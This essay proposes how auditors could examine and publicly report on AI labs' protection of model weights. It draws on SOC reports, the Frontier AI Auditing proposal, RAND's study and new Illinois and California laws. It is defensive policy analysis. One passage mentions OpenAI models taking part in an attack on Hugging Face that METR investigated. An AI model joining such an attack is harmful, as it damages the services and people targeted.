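In March 2020, nearly three years after the launch, Smith told his audience that he had never seen a SOC for Cybersecurity report and asked them to let him know if they had. One accountant's experience can't establish how many reports existed, especially since companies may show them only to their boards. But Smith was a partner who had helped design the examination, so he was more likely than most people to have seen one.

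SOC for Cybersecurity examinations are still available but probably rare, though the later evidence is indirect. Figures on the number of examinations are hard to find, as are published reports by named companies. The sample report in AICPA's guide, *Reporting on an Entity's Cybersecurity Risk Management Program and Controls*, concerns a fictional manufacturer. Blanco-Best (2022), in *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, testified for AICPA that demand for SOC 2 reports "continues to grow exponentially", but made no such claim for SOC for Cybersecurity reports. Two months earlier, AICPA had written in its letter that accountants could give assurance on companies' cybersecurity disclosures "if and when the market demands it". AICPA still sells the guide and has updated it for later changes to the attestation standards.

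Smith offered several reasons to doubt that companies would want it:

- The breadth of the work makes it expensive and raises the chance of a qualified opinion.
- Anyone might read the report, and a serious breach soon after a clean opinion would embarrass both the company and its accountant, and might lead to a class action.
- The opinion is pass or fail, while many companies prefer a maturity score that shows their progress from year to year.
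- Cheaper substitutes exist, such as answering customers' questionnaires, hiring security consultants or adding criteria to a SOC 2 examination.

Accounting firms also had concerns. In 2017, Crowe Horwath was still working out how the new opinions would affect its liability insurance.

Companies pay for SOC 2 examinations, despite the cost and the risk of an embarrassing result, because customers refuse to buy without one. Cost and embarrassment therefore can't fully explain why few companies commission SOC for Cybersecurity reports, which no equivalent group of buyers demands. The AICPA intended these reports for directors, investors, analysts and others, but a board can hire a consultant and keep the findings private, and investors seldom make their money conditional on an accountant's opinion about security. An AI lab would face the same lack of demand unless a government or a large investor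 insisted on the report.

### A report that names weight theft

Suppose a lab commissioned the examination for the whole company over a full calendar year and named the theft of model weights in its objectives. The entries below are invented, but each addresses one of the AICPA's description criteria.

| Criterion | What the lab might write |
|---|---|
| DC2: sensitive information | "The weights of our unreleased models, including checkpoints and copies held by partners" |
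| DC3: objectives | "To prevent criminal groups, and any employee acting alone, from copying these weights" |
| DC4: how the lab sets objectives | "The board approves them each year. It has excluded states that target us specifically." |
| DC6: incidents | "In May, an engineer copied a checkpoint to a personal account. We discovered this nine days later." |
| DC12: vendors and partners | "Two cloud companies hold copies. We review their security before each transfer." |
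| DC19: key policies and processes | "Two people approve every export, and we limit how fast data can leave." |

Under these objectives, the lab would have to disclose that the engineer made a copy, because the lab had set out to prevent an employee from doing that alone. If the objectives had mentioned only customers' data, the lab could have left the incident out.

The accountant's report would be much less specific. AICPA's *Illustrative Accountant’s Report in the Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination* says the accountant examined whether the controls were effective "to achieve the entity's cybersecurity objectives", but its opening paragraphs don't list those objectives. For this lab, a favourable opinion might read, "In our opinion, the controls within the lab's programme were effective throughout the year to achieve its cybersecurity objectives." A lab that had promised only to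 protect confidential information could receive the same opinion. Readers would have to check the description to learn which thieves the lab meant to stop, unless the accountant repeated the objectives beside the opinion.

The accountant would also have to decide whether the engineer's copy should change the opinion. If the engineer had got around the two-person rule in a way that hundreds of colleagues could also have used, a favourable opinion would be hard to justify. Members of the public could not check the tests behind the decision, but they could read about the incident and the opinion in the same document and ask the lab how the two were consistent.

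## Designing a paired confidential report and public letter for model weights

An AI lab's SOC 2 report includes the auditor's tests but will usually cover only the lab's products, while a SOC for Cybersecurity report can cover a whole company but omits the tests. A confidential report and public letter designed for model weights could cover the whole lab, with every test included in the confidential report. The two documents would also have to be useful to people who have never bought anything from the lab.

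### Who needs to know what

Customers mostly want to know whether a service is safe to use. Other readers have different decisions to make, so they need different evidence.

| Reader | Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Whether to spend more on security or delay a model | Every exception, its cause and the plan to repair it |
| Regulator | Whether the lab broke a rule or a promise | The full report, and a chance to question the auditor |
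| Security agency | Whether a foreign state could steal the weights, or already has | Technical findings and records of suspicious activity |
| Insurer | Whether to cover the lab, and at what price | Several years of incidents and exceptions, comparable between labs |
| Partner that holds a copy | Which protections it has to operate itself | The complementary controls, and exceptions that affect its copy |
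| Public | Whether to believe the lab's claims | The auditor's conclusion and its limits |

Companies can already share SOC 2 reports with regulators and business partners. But a report that lists every weakness in how a lab protects its weights is worth stealing, and each new reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 40% with fifty. The lab should therefore give most readers only the parts they need. An insurer, for example, can set a price without knowing which servers hold the weights.

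Security agencies may know more than the auditor about how foreign intelligence services work, but the auditor can't benefit from that knowledge if the agencies see the report only after the examination. Before the examination begins, an agency could suggest attacks for the auditor to test, provided someone on the audit team had the clearance to hear about them.

### A proposal to audit whole AI companies

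*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get access to AI labs' confidential information and check the labs' claims about safety and security. Several of its authors work for organizations that test AI models and could gain business from the idea. The audits would cover misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and information security. A report on model weights would cover only part of information security.

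The proposal treats the company as the main unit of examination because a lab may protect its API well while leaving its training systems and weight storage exposed. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the API's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this uneven protection a "boundary mismatch", and they add that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

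They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. The dates and costs below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main basis for the conclusions | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements, plus tests of one system | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
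| AAL-2 | Months | Direct evidence, including internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Access to every system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

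A Type II SOC 2 examination falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The auditor gathers direct evidence over months, as at AAL-2, but usually about one system that management chose, as at AAL-1. The auditor could not rule out deliberate deception by the company at either level. Completeness is hard to establish even at higher levels, because someone can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

A public letter needs to give both an AAL, which describes how strong the auditor's evidence is, and a RAND security level (SL), which describes which attackers the lab could stop. "AAL-2, SL3 benchmarks" would mean that an auditor had gathered moderately strong evidence of defences against criminal groups and insiders. A lab could also have AAL-1 evidence of SL4 defences, which would be a claim of stronger security based on weaker evidence.

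Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions they were based on change. If an auditor concluded that a lab protects every copy of its weights, and the lab sent a copy to a new cloud provider two months later, the conclusion would lapse until the auditor had checked the provider. A SOC 2 opinion on a past period stays accurate even if the lab changes afterwards, so readers have to work out whether it still describes the lab's security.

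The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The lab could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This would go further than a SOC 3 report, in which the auditor gives an opinion on the controls but not on whether the public document fairly represents the confidential one. An auditor who had to vouch for the summary would find it hard to let the lab leave out a serious exception.

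### Who pays the auditor

Labs would probably pay for these audits at first, as companies do for SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, regulators often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. At 10%, an auditor that charged a lab $1 million a year would need total annual fees of at least $10 million. Large accounting firms could easily meet this limit, but small specialist testers often could not, even though they may understand the labs' systems much better. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to fund audits without relying on the companies being audited.

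An auditor can depend on a lab for access to its models as well as for fees. METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's models took part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free, and METR used a model from the same family as the attackers. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but an auditor that needs a lab's models can lose access to them, so the contract should guarantee access whatever the auditor finds.

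An auditor may also hesitate to write a critical letter if the lab could sue over a fall in its share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who follow agreed practices, but limiting the protection so that an injured person can still sue someone.

### RAND's four approaches

Designing such an audit does not oblige any lab to commission one. In a study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compare four ways for government and industry to improve security at AI labs.

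| Approach | How anyone checks the labs | Security | Compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Third-party audits and vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Third-party audits and vulnerability scans | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
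| Self-regulation with government help | No common check | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies, interviews and other literature, so their order is more informative than the exact grades. The researchers rate industry certification poorly on compliance because only reputational risk would push companies to join. But they see advantages in labs helping to write the rules, since labs might then follow them more sincerely and their engineers know what works in practice. The certifying body would also keep a public registry and disclose noncompliance, so outsiders could tell whether a lab had failed or never applied, which they can't learn from a missing SOC 3 report.

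Mitch and colleagues find that an effective regime needs capable leadership, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The AICPA and the accounting firms can supply a way to verify compliance and some of the institutions. But management still chooses most of the requirements, and a lab that receives an adverse opinion may only lose sales. A lab that adopted the paired documents voluntarily would therefore still be regulating itself, which is the approach RAND rates lowest for security. The documents would matter much more if a government set the requirements and could penalize a lab that failed them.

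Requiring the documents for federal contracts would be a smaller step, since it would reach only labs that want the contracts. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict conditions could deter labs. Brundage and colleagues also recommend using government purchasing, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois has gone further than a purchasing condition and become the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on these developers.

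The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of the framework's ten subjects is how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements for the framework and related disclosures, and gives a detailed assessment of its internal controls.

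The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a change from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work. Accountants make a similar distinction between Type I and Type II reports. But the law doesn't set a standard for protecting the weights, so a lab can make its audit easier by promising less, as it can in a SOC 2 examination.

A SOC 2 report on a lab's API would not satisfy the law. An examination that used the lab's own weight-security practices as added criteria could provide much of the evidence on weight security, but someone would still have to audit the other nine subjects. An accounting firm could lead the whole audit if it had experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants usually use for audits of financial statements. SOC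 2 examinations follow AICPA's attestation standards instead, so a lab would be wise to ask the state whether it accepts those standards.

The Illinois report must name everyone involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature, whereas a SOC 2 report normally carries only the firm's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. A SOC 3 report might serve as the summary, but an auditor could not sensibly restrict the use of a SOC 2 report if the lab had to post a redacted copy online.

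Illinois therefore already requires a version of the pairing, with two flaws for anyone concerned about weight theft:

- The lab decides what to redact. It may remove whatever it needs to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, but the law provides no independent arbiter. Officials who request the report may also receive only a redacted copy, so the state could know less than the lab's board.
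- A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident", which the lab must report within 72 hours, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign state could copy a model and use it quietly for years without triggering that duty.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's earlier law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report on their safety practices but not to commission an annual audit. Brundage and colleagues compared the rules and found that both laws fully cover information security. A lab could use a SOC-type report to support what it publishes under either law, though neither requires one.

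California's newer laws deal mainly with who may do the checking. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, announced the signing of SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026. By 2028, a state agency must act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The summary lists duties for the agency and the organizations but none for the labs. In lawsuits over harm from a certified model, an earlier draft would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The summary of the final law includes no such protection, so labs have less reason to volunteer for verification.

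A SOC-type report can't satisfy SB 813, because the law does not require labs to produce a report. An accounting firm could seek to become a verification organization, but experience with SOC 2 alone would be poor evidence that it can assess AI risks. On the same day, California enacted a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry could help readers of a public letter check the firm that signed it.

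A lab that has signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice could add the code's measures for protecting weights to the criteria an accountant tests it against. The result would be useful evidence on that part of the code, but it would not cover the code's other risks, and European regulators could ask for more.

American labs may eventually face a single national audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois agency must list any federal rules with equivalent or stricter audit and reporting requirements, so that a lab can comply with those instead. A federal scheme could then reuse a report format that worked for model weights in Illinois.

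### What the public letter should contain

A public letter has to tell outsiders enough to interpret the opinion without helping a thief much. The table shows how each item fares against both aims.

| Item | What outsiders learn | What an attacker gains | How to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments covered | Whether anyone examined research storage and training clusters | Almost nothing, since every lab has them | By type, without locations |
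| Environments excluded | Which copies nobody examined | A hint about where to look | By type, with the reason |
| Attacker level | Which thieves the defences should stop | Which thieves they may not stop | As a published level |
| Period and expiry | How old the evidence is | Very little | With exact dates |
| Suppliers | Whether other companies hold copies, and who tested them | More companies to attack | By number and type, with names only if already public |
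| Opinion | Whether the controls met the criteria | A sign of weakness if it is qualified | In standard wording |
| Exceptions by class | What kind of control failed | A weakness to exploit until the lab repairs it | After a successful retest, or at a fixed deadline |
| Known thefts | Whether anyone is known to have copied weights | Whether the lab noticed | Without the method, and after a delay if investigators need one |
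| Auditor | Whose work they are relying on | A firm to break into or a person to recruit | The firm and lead auditor, but not the specialists |

Without a list of exclusions, readers of the public letter would assume that the examination covered everything. Although the exclusions look like the most dangerous item to publish, a capable attacker will already expect research storage to exist, and an unexamined environment isn't necessarily weak. A lab that considers an exclusion too dangerous to disclose has good reason to have that environment examined instead.

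Disclosing in the public letter what the lab knows about thefts can help a thief. A thief who reads "we know of no theft" learns that nobody has noticed, and one who reads about an unexplained theft learns that investigators are looking. A statement that the lab knows of no theft is still worth publishing, because a thief would probably guess as much from the lab's silence. The lab could delay disclosing an unexplained theft until investigators no longer needed secrecy, provided that it told a regulator at once.

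Publicly naming the lead auditor helps foreign spies choose a target, but Brundage and colleagues report that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. The specialists who tested the defences are even more valuable targets, and the public gains little from knowing their names.

The expiry date matters because even an annual letter can rest on old evidence. Suppose an audit covers 2028, the auditor takes four and a half months to finish, as METR's did, and the lab publishes the letter 30 days later. The letter appears in mid-June 2029 and remains the newest one until June 2030, when its latest evidence is more than 17 months old. By then, the lab's best model may be one that did not exist during the audit.

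An invented letter might read:

> We examined, at AAL-2, how the lab protected its model weights during 2028. We covered its training clusters, research storage, internal testing and the servers that answer customers' requests. We did not examine copies at one outside evaluator, which refused us access. We used RAND's SL3 benchmarks, which address organized criminals and insiders. We did not assess the lab's defences against states. Two cloud companies hold copies of the weights. We tested the relevant controls at one and relied on the other's SOC 2 report. In our opinion, the controls met the benchmarks throughout the year, except that the lab was slow to remove some employees' access to weights. The lab has since fixed this control, and we have retested it. We know of no theft of weights during the year. This letter expires on 30 June 2030, or earlier if the lab stores weights in an environment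 that we did not examine.

The public letter is about as long as the opinion in many SOC 3 reports. It would help a thief a little, mainly by identifying the evaluator. It would also put pressure on that evaluator to let the auditor in next year.

### Accountants, inspectors or testers

The main reasons to use accountants are their existing rules, experience and contracts with labs. But Brundage and colleagues warn that financial audits can focus so much on procedure that they miss larger problems, and that the public expects an audit to rule out fraud when auditors promise much less. Readers of a letter about model weights could just as easily assume that it rules out theft.

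Government inspectors could order a lab to open its systems, and the government may know which methods foreign spies are using. These advantages help explain RAND's high rating for standards enforced by government. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. A European customer might also not believe an American agency's statement about an American lab, and a lab might fear that the inspecting government wanted the weights for itself.

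Some security experts would put more faith in penetration testers who try to steal the weights. These testers can combine small weaknesses that seem harmless separately, and Brundage and colleagues consider such testing essential for security audits. But a test gives little evidence about the rest of the year. A team that failed to get in during October wouldn't know whether a former employee still had access in March.

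For model weights, the best arrangement is probably for a government to set the requirements and for a lead auditor to hire both accountants and testers and take responsibility for the whole letter. The accountants' and testers' results will sometimes conflict. The accountants might find no exceptions in twelve months of records, while the testers copy a dummy model out of research storage in two weeks. An ordinary SOC 2 opinion could still be favourable if the lab had repaired the fault. In a letter about theft, the auditor should count the testers' success as an exception, and should qualify the opinion unless they can show that a real thief would have been stopped.
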